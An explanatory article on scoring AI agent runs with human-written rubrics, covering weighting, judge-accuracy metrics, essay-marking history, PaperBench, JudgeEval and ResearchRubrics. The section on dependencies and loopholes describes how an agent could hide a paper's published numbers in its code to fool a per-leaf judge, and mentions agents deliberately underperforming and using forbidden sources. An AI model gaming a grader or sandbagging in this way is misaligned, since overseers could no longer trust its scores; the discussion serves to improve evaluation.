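# Scoring AI agent runs with human-written rubrics: how criteria are written, how they are checked, and how the method compares with a single overall judgement

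## What it means to score an agent run against a rubric

Rubric-based scoring is a way to grade the work of AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it search, run commands and edit files, and it works until it finishes a task or runs out of time. For each task, people write a rubric, a list of requirements in ordinary language. A second language model reads the agent's work and decides whether the work meets each requirement, and a rule turns these decisions into a score.

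An *agent run* is one attempt at one task. A *criterion* is a single requirement, and the *rubric* is the full list of criteria for the task, including any weights. Many AI papers instead call each criterion "a rubric". The *judge* is the model that applies the criteria.

An agent run leaves two kinds of evidence to score. One is the *trajectory*, the record of everything the agent did and every reply its tools gave. The other is whatever the agent changed or made, such as files, database entries or a report. The two may not match. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when what matters is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Both kinds of evidence can also be very long. In the runs collected for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and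 colleagues, 2026), research reports averaged 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and coding agents' trajectories averaged 49,400.

Sometimes a program can grade all this. If the task is to fix a bug, a script can run the project's tests. But a script accepts only the answers its writer foresaw. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grading code rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after engineers fixed the grading and the tasks and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, so the overly strict grading explains only part of the increase. On another test, the same model failed because it used a loophole in an airline's policy, even though this served the customer better than the expected solution.

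A better script might fix those faults. But it may be impossible to write a script that grades a legal memo or a research report, because many different texts would be acceptable. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, uses rubrics because no program could grade what the agents produced.

### Three ways to grade one task

Suppose an office manager gives an agent a folder containing a year of invoices from the firm's courier and a quote from a rival, and asks for a spreadsheet of monthly costs and a one-page memo on whether to switch. The rival is cheaper, but its quote leaves out Saturday deliveries, which the firm depends on. The agent produces a correct spreadsheet and a fluent memo that recommends switching. The memo states the yearly saving but doesn't mention the Saturday problem. It also says the rival delivers 98%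 of parcels on time, a figure that does not appear in the folder.

A script could check the spreadsheet well by comparing its twelve totals with twelve known numbers, which costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. A script could not check the memo reliably. It could search for the word "Saturday", but a memo might use that word and get the point wrong, or make the point correctly with "weekend" instead.

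In *overall judging*, also called holistic judging, the judge receives the task, the two files and perhaps the trajectory, and is asked to return one mark out of ten. Nobody has to write any criteria, and the judge is free to weigh qualities that nobody would have thought to list. But if the judge returns an 8, the manager can't tell whether it overlooked the Saturday problem or noticed it and thought it minor. Peng and colleagues say that a single score easily hides critical errors in long agent outputs. They give this as a reason for their study, which did not test it, but the example shows how it could happen.

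With a rubric, somebody who knows the task decides beforehand what matters:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet's twelve monthly totals match the invoices | 4 | met | 4 |
| The memo points out that the rival's quote excludes Saturday deliveries | 3 | not met | 0 |
| The memo recommends one courier and gives the yearly difference in cost | 2 | met | 2 |
| The memo fits on one page | 1 | met | 1 |
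| The memo contains a figure that no file in the folder supports | −2 | met | −2 |

A criterion's *weight* is a number that sets how much it counts. A negative weight marks a fault, so "met" in the last row means the run has that fault.

The three methods are easy to combine, so a script could check the first row and a judge could score the other four. Anthropic's guide recommends using code wherever it works. For everything else, it recommends calling the judge separately for each dimension of quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing. The guide calls a task well posed if two experts working independently would reach the same verdict on a run, and it warns that vague rubrics also produce inconsistent judgments. The criterion "The memo fits on one page" passes this test, but "The memo is persuasive" probably does not.

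### From verdicts to a score

*Aggregation* is the rule that turns the separate verdicts into one score. The basic rule gives each criterion a verdict v of 1 if the run meets it and 0 if not, multiplies by the weight w, and divides by the most that a faultless run could earn:

score = (sum of w × v over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

The courier memo earns 4 + 0 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 5 points out of a possible 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, so its score is 0.5. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), which describes a test of language models by the legal software company Harvey, states the same rule in words. Harvey uses negative weights because a lawyer has to spend time finding and correcting an invented fact, which makes an otherwise complete draft less valuable.

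The denominator excludes negative weights, so a perfect run scores exactly 1 and faults can only lower the score. The score can fall below zero, as it would for an agent that delivered no spreadsheet and wrote a rambling three-page memo with an invented figure and no recommendation, which would score −0.2. If every weight is positive, the score is the weighted share of criteria that the run meets.

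The score depends on the weights, which are someone's opinion. If the manager thought the Saturday problem decisive and gave it a weight of 8, the same verdicts would give the memo a score of 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a task as complete only if the run passes every criterion. Under that rule, the courier memo would score 0.

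The judge's mistakes also affect the score in proportion to the weights. If the judge missed that the 98% figure was invented, the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. If it instead miscounted the pages, the score would drop to 0.4.

### How to tell whether a judge is right

To measure such mistakes, researchers need verdicts they trust more than the judge's. They ask people to judge the same runs against the same criteria, often with another review where two people disagree, and treat the final human verdict as the *gold label*.

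An example in Peng and colleagues, condensed from a real case, shows the kind of error a judge can make. An assistant had a hidden instruction never to reveal secrets, and a user asked it to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant refused, but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The criterion was whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered "yes" because the assistant had refused to reveal secrets, but the gold label was "no". The judge had assessed the refusal, which was correct, instead of whether the assistant had disclosed its instructions.

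Errors of this sort must be counted carefully when one verdict is more common than the other. Suppose a run meets 67 of 100 criteria according to the gold labels. One judge answers "met" every time without reading anything. Another reads the run but marks some met criteria as unmet and some unmet criteria as met.

| | Always answers "met" | Reads the run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 67 met criteria | 67 | 60 |
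| Correct on the 33 unmet criteria | 0 | 27 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.71 |
| F1 for "met" | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Macro F1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, and it gives the first judge too high a score, since that judge is useless. *Balanced accuracy* corrects this by averaging the share correct among the met criteria and the share correct among the unmet ones. The first judge gets 100% and 0%, which average to 50%, the same as the expected score from tossing a coin. The second judge gets 60 ÷ 67 and 27 ÷ 33, or 90% and 82%.

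*Cohen's kappa* starts from the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "met":

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The gold labels are "met" 67% of the time and the first judge marks "met" 100% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0 = 0.67. Observed agreement is also 0.67, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.67) ÷ (1 − 0.67) = 0. The second judge marks "met" 66% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.67 × 0.66 + 0.33 × 0.34, or about 0.55. Observed agreement is 0.87, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or about 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

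*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met). The first judge has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.80. That looks good, but this F1 gives no credit for correctly identifying unmet criteria. *Macro F1* averages the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet" verdicts. The first judge never identifies an unmet criterion, so its F1 for "unmet" is 0 and its macro F1 is 0.40. A paper that reports only "F1" could mean either measure, so readers should check which one it uses.

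Kappa depends on how common each label is, as well as on how often annotators agree. Two groups of human annotators labelled all of Peng and colleagues' test set and agreed on 90.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.808. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of almost exactly one half, which means that "met" and "not met" were about equally common. If both groups had answered "met" nine times in ten, the same 90.4% would have given a kappa of only 0.47. This makes it hard to compare kappas from test sets with different proportions of met criteria. None of these measures accounts for the weights, so a judge can do well on all of them and still be wrong about the one criterion that carries half the score.

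### Essay marking and the first rubrics for language models

Long before language models existed, examiners argued over whether to give a school essay one mark or several. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019), an annotated history, distinguishes holistic scoring from analytic scoring. In holistic scoring, each reader gives the whole essay a single mark, and the final score combines at least two independent readings. In analytic scoring, the reader works through a checklist and rates each item on its own scale.

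An early large comparison dates from about 1934. Ten experienced teachers marked seventy-five essays by general impression, then marked a second set of similar quality analytically, using a weighted scale for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. The impression marks were more spread out, and the analytic marks were more lenient. A few years later, B. M. D. Cast had twelve teachers mark forty compositions and found that the analytic method was best at telling candidates apart, with general impression almost as good.

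Stephen Wiseman, who ran an entrance examination in the English county of Devon, argued in 1949 for a single overall mark. He had often marked essays analytically, giving separate marks for different qualities, and found that "the obvious 'best' essay is not at the top of the list". The natural objection to any rubric is still that adding up separate marks can rank work in an order no competent reader would accept. Wiseman granted that separate marks were more useful for teaching, because they show a pupil what to improve.

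American testers took up the same question. Coward (1950), in *The Method of Reading the Foreign Service Examination in English Composition*, compared "atomistic" and "holistic" grading to find which was more reliable and whether both measured the same abilities. Her results are hard to interpret because, as Haswell and Elliot point out, she told only the holistic readers how to distribute their marks along the scale. Coffman and Kurfman (1966), in *Single Score Versus Multiple Score Reading of the American History Advanced Placement Examination*, had four readers mark history essays both ways and found no definite evidence that one method was more reliable. They did find that standards differed between readers and that each reader's standards drifted during the marking. The dependable remedy in this literature is to combine several readers' marks, which works with either method.

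These results apply only loosely to AI agents, because the examiners placed essays on scales with many steps, while an AI judge usually answers yes or no. Education specialists might not call a list of yes-or-no criteria a rubric. *Appropriate Criteria* (2018), a review of rubrics in higher education, uses the word only for criteria that come with descriptions of several levels of performance, and separates rubrics from checklists. By that definition, the courier rubric is a weighted checklist, as are many rubrics in AI research.

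Starace and colleagues cite two earlier uses of rubrics with language models as precedents. In the first, *ARB*, Sawada, Paleka and colleagues (2023) wanted to grade the intermediate steps of solutions to advanced mathematics and physics problems. They wrote a few rubrics by hand as examples, and GPT-4 then wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem from a reference solution and used it to grade its own answers. Its scores correlated with those of human graders at between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the type of problem. But it gave undeserved credit in 18% to 40% of cases and wrongly withheld credit in only 5% to 12%. On proofs, it gave itself an average of 3.8 points where people gave 2.65, although the correlation was 0.82. A judge that is too generous to every answer can still correlate well with human graders, which is another reason to look at errors in each direction separately. The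 worst cases were attempts that had nothing to do with the rubric, to which GPT-4 gave some credit and people gave none.

The second precedent is BigLaw Bench, for which Harvey's legal researchers wrote a separate rubric for each task. Its core tasks asked for a single piece of work, such as a chronology of trial documents or a board resolution, with no agent involved. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general-purpose models' scores rose from about 60% to 90% within two years, and that tasks graded by expert-written criteria measured what models could do more accurately than the other methods the company had tried. This is a vendor's judgement of its own test. Harvey has nonetheless put considerable work into the approach. The benchmark's successor for agents, which Grupen and colleagues released in May 2026, has more than 1,200 tasks and over 75,000 criteria.

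## PaperBench: rubrics written with the authors of research papers

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 20 tasks, each based on a machine-learning paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, whereas Harvey's lawyers wrote rubrics for tasks they had devised themselves. In each task, an agent is given the paper and must write code from scratch that reproduces its experimental results. Starace and colleagues estimate that each task would take a human expert at least several days.

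The agent receives the paper and an addendum, a file of clarifications from the paper's authors. It does not see the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what needs replicating. It may search the web, but it may not look at the authors' code or at other people's replications. The team searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, checked the hits by hand and gave 10 of 646 runs a score of zero.

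The agent submits a folder of code with a script, reproduce.sh, that should run every experiment. Before grading, the team copies the folder to a clean machine with one graphics processor and runs the script there, so a table of results that the agent typed into a file while working gets no credit. The scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, though the limit was 12 hours, which suggests that most agents attempted only a small part of each paper.

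### A tree of criteria

The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, with between 69 and 1,963 for each paper. A flat list that long would be hard to write and even harder to weight, so PaperBench arranges the criteria as a tree. The top node is the statement that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. The writers split it into main parts and split those again until they reach the leaves, which are single criteria that a judge can pass or fail. A requirement is met when all its parts are met, so the judge only has to grade the leaves.

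Each item also has a weight relative to the other items under the same parent. The weight reflects how important the item is to the paper, not how hard it is to program. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores.

Suppose a paper proposes a way to shrink an image classifier by removing the connections it uses least, and reports that accuracy hardly falls. A very small rubric for it might look like this:

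| Branch and its weight | Leaf criterion | Weight | Verdict | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | The code removes the least-used connections | 3 | pass | 25% |
| Method (2) | The code retrains the smaller network | 1 | fail | 8.3% |
| Main experiment (3) | The code measures accuracy before and after | 1 | pass | 12.5% |
| Main experiment (3) | Running the script produces both measurements | 1 | pass | 12.5% |
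| Main experiment (3) | Accuracy falls by less than one point | 2 | fail | 25% |
| Comparison (1) | The code implements an older method | 1 | fail | 8.3% |
| Comparison (1) | The older method loses more accuracy | 1 | fail | 8.3% |

The method branch scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, the main experiment (1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5 and the comparison 0. The whole submission scores (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6 = 0.5. The last column comes from multiplying the shares along the path from the top. For example, the main experiment has 3/6 of the total and its first leaf has 1/4 of that, so the leaf's share of the total is 12.5%.

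The tree limits how much any one part of a paper can count toward the score, however many leaves that part has. In the rubric for a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves concern whether an experiment has run. Those leaves would account for 92% of the score in a flat list with equal weights, but in the tree their share depends on the weights the writers gave to the branches above them. The benchmark's overall result is a plain average over the 20 papers, so this paper counts for a twentieth of it despite having almost a quarter of all the leaves.

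The drawback is that nobody sets a leaf's share of the total score directly. A writer who compares three siblings may not notice whether a leaf several levels below them counts for a thousandth of the score or a tenth. Starace and colleagues accept that their rubrics reflect choices and that many others for the same papers would be just as valid.

### How the team wrote the rubrics

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and their colleagues reviewed it over several rounds. One of the paper's authors, working under a formal agreement, then corrected it and answered questions about anything the paper left unclear. The team recorded those answers in the addendum. It put reference information that the judge needed, but that would have helped the agent too much, in a second addendum for the judge alone. The team approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to take part. It had already excluded papers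 that gave too little detail to replicate, as well as those that needed several machines, closed models or new data from human participants.

The writers kept splitting each requirement until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each part in less than 15 minutes. For example, one rubric for a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward) has a requirement near the top that the necessary methods have been implemented. Below it are requirements for the model's architecture, then its encoder-decoder network, then the encoder alone. The leaf under the encoder, which is not split further, requires the code to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down. Experts could disagree about whether "the necessary methods" are there, but they could check the leaf by reading a few lines of code.

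Writing a rubric this precise, along with its addendum, took many tens of hours over several weeks, and the team found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality. The team also tried using models to write rubrics. OpenAI's o1 was very good at explaining and summarising papers, but it could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish, and checking a machine-written rubric of this size was difficult.

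Later work suggests that a model can list many of the criteria. *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) describes a system that automatically extracts an average of 164 criteria from each paper. These criteria covered 79% of PaperBench's leaves, but only 60% of the criteria corresponded to anything in the experts' rubrics. Most of the leaves the system missed depended on figures or on material outside the paper's text. Most of the surplus criteria concerned basic definitions and formulas that the experts had left out. So the experts contributed both knowledge from beyond the text and judgement about what didn't matter.

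An expert's rubric can still leave out things the expert would care about on seeing the work. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists wrote rubrics for open research problems before seeing any AI-written papers on them, then reviewed the papers. The rubrics matched the scientists' later judgements well on the conditions they had set in advance, but less well on scientific merit. One reviewer complained that a paper did not "tell a story", which no criterion had covered. PaperBench is less exposed to this problem because the results to be replicated are already known.

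### What the judge reads

The leaves come in three kinds, and the kind determines which files the judge sees:

| Kind of leaf | Question for the judge | Number | Files shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Does the source code contain a correct implementation? | 3,674 | documentation, source code, reproduce.sh |
| Execution | Did running the script carry this step out? | 4,076 | the same, plus the log of the run |
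| Result Match | Do the results agree with the paper's? | 566 | documentation, reproduce.sh, the log, files the run created or changed |

Starace and colleagues use three kinds of leaf in each rubric, called Code Development, Execution and Result Match. In principle Result Match would be enough, since code that reproduces every result has replicated the paper. But an agent that wrote most of the code correctly and made one fatal mistake would then score zero, and a benchmark on which nearly every agent scores zero can't show progress. Grading the code alone wouldn't work either, because a judge often can't tell from reading code whether it runs correctly. A submission without a reproduce.sh file fails every Execution and Result Match leaf.

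Their judge, *SimpleJudge*, is a language model that grades one leaf at a time. Its prompt contains the paper, both addenda, the leaf's criterion, the criteria before it in the tree, and files from the submission. The model first describes a correct solution, then describes what it finds in the files, and then gives a score of 0 or 1 with its reasons. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score from this text. The judge's instructions are to be strict, to ignore matters outside the criterion, and to treat anything that seems to be missing as a failure.

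Submissions are often too long to fit in the prompt, so SimpleJudge chooses files in stages. It first drops files that are irrelevant because of their type or location, such as those in folders of installed software. For Result Match leaves, it keeps only documentation and any data files that date from after the script started running. If the remaining files fit with 10,000 tokens to spare, the judge receives all of them. Otherwise it gets a list of file names, ranks them by relevance to the criterion and receives the top ten files, or as many of those as fit. If the relevant code is in a file with an uninformative name, the judge may never see it, and its instructions then lead it to fail the leaf.

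The judge rereads the paper and the files for every leaf. Grading one submission uses about 50 million input tokens, or roughly 120,000 per leaf for a rubric of average length. Some later projects let the judge search for evidence on its own. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a coding agent has ten minutes to explore the files before it marks each criterion between 0 and 1.

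### JudgeEval and later tests of judges

To test SimpleJudge, Starace and colleagues built a second benchmark, *JudgeEval*. They took partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from a development set, and graded every leaf by hand. Some replications were new code, and others were altered versions of the original authors' code. The team ran SimpleJudge with five different models and compared its verdicts with the human grades. The F1 figures are averages over the papers, and the prices are from March 2025.

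| Model used as judge | F1, all leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

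The team chose o3-mini as the judge, which was almost as accurate as o1 for less than a tenth of the price. It estimated that a human grader would cost $1,200 a paper, based on 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. The team calls the judge a reasonable stand-in for a human but acknowledges that an expert is more accurate.

The judge's results by leaf type are more concerning than the overall figure. The judge was best at comparing results and worst at assessing code, yet agents in 2025 earned nearly all their points for code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, scored 35.4% on Code Development leaves, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match. Its total therefore depended mostly on the verdicts the judge was most likely to get wrong.

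All these judges are models from 2024 and early 2025. *Idea2Plan* (2025) applied the same design to research plans instead of code. Two people independently graded 30 plans and agreed on 88.4% of the verdicts (kappa 0.768), and a third person settled the rest. As a judge, GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937. Every model tested passed unmet criteria more often than it failed met ones. Research plans are far shorter than folders of code, so a judge that does well on plans might do worse on PaperBench.

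Starace and colleagues also warn that their judge can give different verdicts on the same submission. Newer models seem much more consistent, at least on short material. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about software five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. A consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake, so repeating the grading does not replace a comparison with human verdicts.

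### Scores since 2025

In the original experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0% and o1 averaged 13.2%. When the team prevented agents from stopping early, o1's score rose to 24.4%. On three of the papers, the team compared o1 with people who had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning. The best of three human attempts per paper averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

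The team also released a cheaper variant, *PaperBench Code-Dev*, which skips the run on a clean machine and grades only the Code Development leaves. Grading costs about $10 a paper instead of $66, but the scores are not equivalent to full PaperBench scores. If the remaining leaves are averaged by weight as before, the submission in the worked example would score 0.75 under Code-Dev, because its failure to match the main result no longer counts. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, and its scores there correlated only weakly with its full scores, at 0.48.

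Many later scores reported as "PaperBench" are Code-Dev scores. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Qwen published a table in which Qwen3.8-Max scores 93.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 88.8% and 80.3%. According to a note under the table, these are Code-Dev results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Current agents appear to have passed the best human attempts from 2025, which earned 72.4% on the code criteria for three papers, though the papers and the judge differ. Scores may also now be too close to the maximum to distinguish the leading models. A judge that wrongly failed 5% of met criteria would give a perfect submission about 95%, and the top three models are only 4.2 points apart.

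The choice of judge makes comparisons harder still. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) also uses Code-Dev, but its judge is GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in JudgeEval, so its scores can't be compared with Qwen's. Comparing agents graded by the same judge is safer. For *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, researchers graded 303 attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol and again with the stronger Claude Fable 5.1. The stronger judge was stricter, but the gap between the two leading agents hardly changed. It was 11.28 points under one judge and 11.58 under the other.

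Scores that include running the code are rarer. OpenAI's December 2025 safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex uses the ten of the twenty papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and ranks the model above the company's earlier ones. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the idea to other sciences with 93 tasks. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of 59.08%, but it passes the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. The agents tested average about 62% on both modelling and execution but 43% on validation, where they must reproduce a paper's key results. Agents have improved greatly since 2025, but they are still better at writing plausible code than at matching the results.

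### Does a better judge need a coarser rubric?

Grading hundreds of leaves is expensive, so the team tried *pruned* rubrics. They joined the text of everything below a chosen depth into one long criterion, and the judge gave it a single mark between 0 and 1. They report results for one JudgeEval submission, with o3-mini as judge and three repeats. Cutting the tree at depth 3 gave nearly the same total as grading every leaf, at a tenth of the cost. They call this preliminary and mention other cases in which pruning worked badly.

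Starace and colleagues also claim more generally that a rubric can be less finely divided when the judge is more reliable. They expect graders to score whole branches instead of individual leaves as models improve. The pruning experiment can't confirm this, because it used only one judge. It also compared total scores, in which a mark that is too high on one branch can offset one that is too low on another. A pruned rubric still contains every word of the full one, so pruning lowers grading costs without reducing the work of writing the rubric.

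Whether a judge can make fewer decisions from the same text is therefore a separate question from whether people can write less text. The evidence on reducing the number of decisions is mixed. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), researchers gave judges the same checks for a report in several forms, including a yes-or-no list and a paragraph to be read as a whole. Neither the form nor the choice between three Claude models of different sizes made much difference to how many reports passed. This result favours pruning, but the longest of these rubrics had 12 checks. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges on whether answers follow instructions, found that separate calls for each criterion were more reliable than one pass through the whole list. A likely reason is that a judge overlooks some criteria when working through many at once. That risk is probably greater in PaperBench, where a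 branch can contain dozens of leaves.

The idea that people can write less has weaker support. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, judges that received no checks and gave a free verdict passed every correct report, but also most reports that had missed a finding. Haiku, the smallest model, passed 83.3% of these incomplete reports, the middle-sized Sonnet passed all of them, and Opus, the largest, passed 75.0%. Size helped a little, but it did not make up for the missing checks. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges on research agents, adding a rubric improved every compared model's detection of flaws in final reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not a weak judge, improved the most, by 33.7 percentage points.

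*PrismaCoder* (2026) compares one overall score with rubric scoring on 100 pieces of generated code, using Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 as judges. Agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 to 0.51 with the overall score and 0.86 to 0.92 with the rubric. The human raters also used the rubric when the models did, so some of the increase must come from people and models following the same instructions. But the low agreement without a rubric suggests that strong judges still differ from people when neither has instructions on what to look for.

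Two findings suggest the opposite. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a system that learns to write rubrics for a judge. It had to write precise criteria for a very small judge but could write vague ones for judges up to about twenty times larger. This fits the claim that a stronger judge can work with a coarser rubric. But training with the precise criteria produced better models, so a judge may work with vague criteria without grading well by them. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that removing the detailed criteria from exam rubrics, while keeping the official answers, raised the judges' marks by only 0.016 of the full mark and slightly increased disagreement between judges.

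The exam result may apply to some of PaperBench's leaves, because the judge always has the paper, which works as an official answer for criteria about published numbers. But the paper does not specify which results matter most or which details an agent may change, so the rubric's writers had to decide. The claim therefore seems plausible about how a strong judge applies a rubric, but doubtful about how much thought writing one takes. Testing it properly would require several judges of different strength to grade the same replications at several depths of the tree, with human verdicts for comparison.

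### Dependencies and loopholes

The worked example has a fault that Starace and colleagues acknowledge in their own rubrics. The submission failed to retrain the smaller network, yet it earned 12.5% of the total because its script measured accuracy before and after. The paper never proposed the network that was measured. In PaperBench, later items under a parent generally depend on earlier ones, but the tree doesn't record which earlier items a given leaf requires. The team suggests adding a graph of these dependencies to future rubrics. A scoring program could then withhold credit for a result until the steps it depends on had passed.

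The team also can't rule out loopholes among so many criteria. One possible loophole is that the judge grades a Result Match leaf from the script's log and any new data files, without seeing the source code. If an agent hid the paper's published numbers in its code and had the script write them to a new file, the file would pass the date check and the numbers would match the paper. The judge might find the trick while grading the Code Development and Execution leaves, but it grades each leaf separately and would not use that finding when grading the Result Match leaf. Starace and colleagues did not test submissions built to deceive the judge. They leave that to future work, along with the possibility that an agent might deliberately score below its ability.

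## ResearchRubrics: testing how specific a criterion should be

PaperBench's judge can compare a replication with the numbers in a published paper, but many requests to AI agents have no such reference. For example, two good reports on whether social media has done society more good than harm may share few facts and reach opposite conclusions. The criteria have to be specific enough to catch a poor report, but not so specific that they fail a good one. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how the wording of criteria affects a judge's agreement with people. The benchmark, led by the data company Scale AI, covers *deep research* agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a long report with sources.

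### HealthBench and the limits of expert agreement

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, had already applied expert criteria to open-ended answers on a large scale. It has 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. A model reads a conversation and writes the next reply, without searching or using tools. The physicians wrote criteria for what the reply should contain or avoid, with weights from −10 to +10.

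OpenAI also had physicians grade replies, so we can measure how often experts disagree about the same criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a little under 0.4. OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians and agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

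Better wording would have removed little of this disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in the physicians' verdicts, but at most 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Criteria that called for value judgements produced slightly more disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Even so, these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was particular to each case. However, the 34 criteria came out of a consensus among physicians, so the worst wording had probably been removed before anyone measured its effect.

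### How the team wrote 2,593 criteria

ResearchRubrics has 101 requests on subjects such as business planning, history and consumer choices. Each request has its own rubric of 20 to 43 criteria. People wrote every criterion because the team feared that anyone correcting a model's draft would stay too close to it.

Three people worked on each rubric in turn. The first wrote the request and the criteria, the second sent them back for changes until they were good enough, and the third reviewed them independently and made final adjustments. All had a strong background in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but they were not specialists in the way HealthBench's physicians were. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request.

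In the team's social media example, one criterion, with a weight of +5, is "The response identifies at least 5 societal domains", followed by examples that include mental health and the economy. Another takes off 4 points if the report "contains blanket statements", especially about mental health, without citations. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the reviewing process with drafts of the +5 criterion. An early draft gave one point if the report "talk[ed] about different stuff like politics". The second draft required "a few key areas". The final version replaced "a few" with a number and added the examples.

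Weights run from −5 to +5. The team calls a criterion mandatory if its weight is 4 or 5 in either direction, and optional otherwise. A report that fails a mandatory requirement is supposed to be inadequate, but the score is the same weighted sum as in the courier example, so mandatory criteria only count for more than optional ones. A report can miss a criterion worth 5 and more than make up for it by meeting two optional ones worth 3 each.

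ResearchRubrics also separates explicit requirements, which the request states, from implicit ones, which a knowledgeable reader would expect. For example, a good explanation of a medical treatment mentions side effects even if nobody asked about them. Implicit requirements make up 39.4% of the criteria and explicit ones 27.7%. The rest concern synthesis of sources, references, clarity and following instructions. In tasks with at least one failure, implicit requirements accounted for an average of 45% to 49% of each task's failures. They were harder for agents to meet, but much of that share reflects how many of them there are.

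The judge receives the finished report and one criterion at a time. It doesn't open the pages the report cites, so a report with an invented source can pass a criterion that requires a source.

### One criterion in four wordings

Suppose a town's shopkeepers ask an agent whether closing the high street to cars would harm their trade, and they want evidence from other towns. A good report should contain measurements of what happened elsewhere. Someone could write that criterion in at least four ways:

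| Version | Criterion | Bad report that could pass | Good report that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | The report covers the effect on shops well | Two fluent pages claiming that shops usually gain, without figures | A short report with two well-sourced figures, if the judge expects more discussion |
| Specific | The report gives a measured change in trade for at least two towns, with a source for each | One with figures for two towns and invented sources | One that measures trade by the share of empty shops, if the judge takes "trade" to mean sales |
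| Specific with examples | The same, but "trade (e.g., sales, visitor numbers or empty shops)" | One with invented sources, as before | One that uses card payments, if the judge treats the list as complete |
| Too narrow | The report gives the percentage change in retail sales in Ghent and Pontevedra | One that states both percentages without a source | Any report with equally good evidence from other towns |

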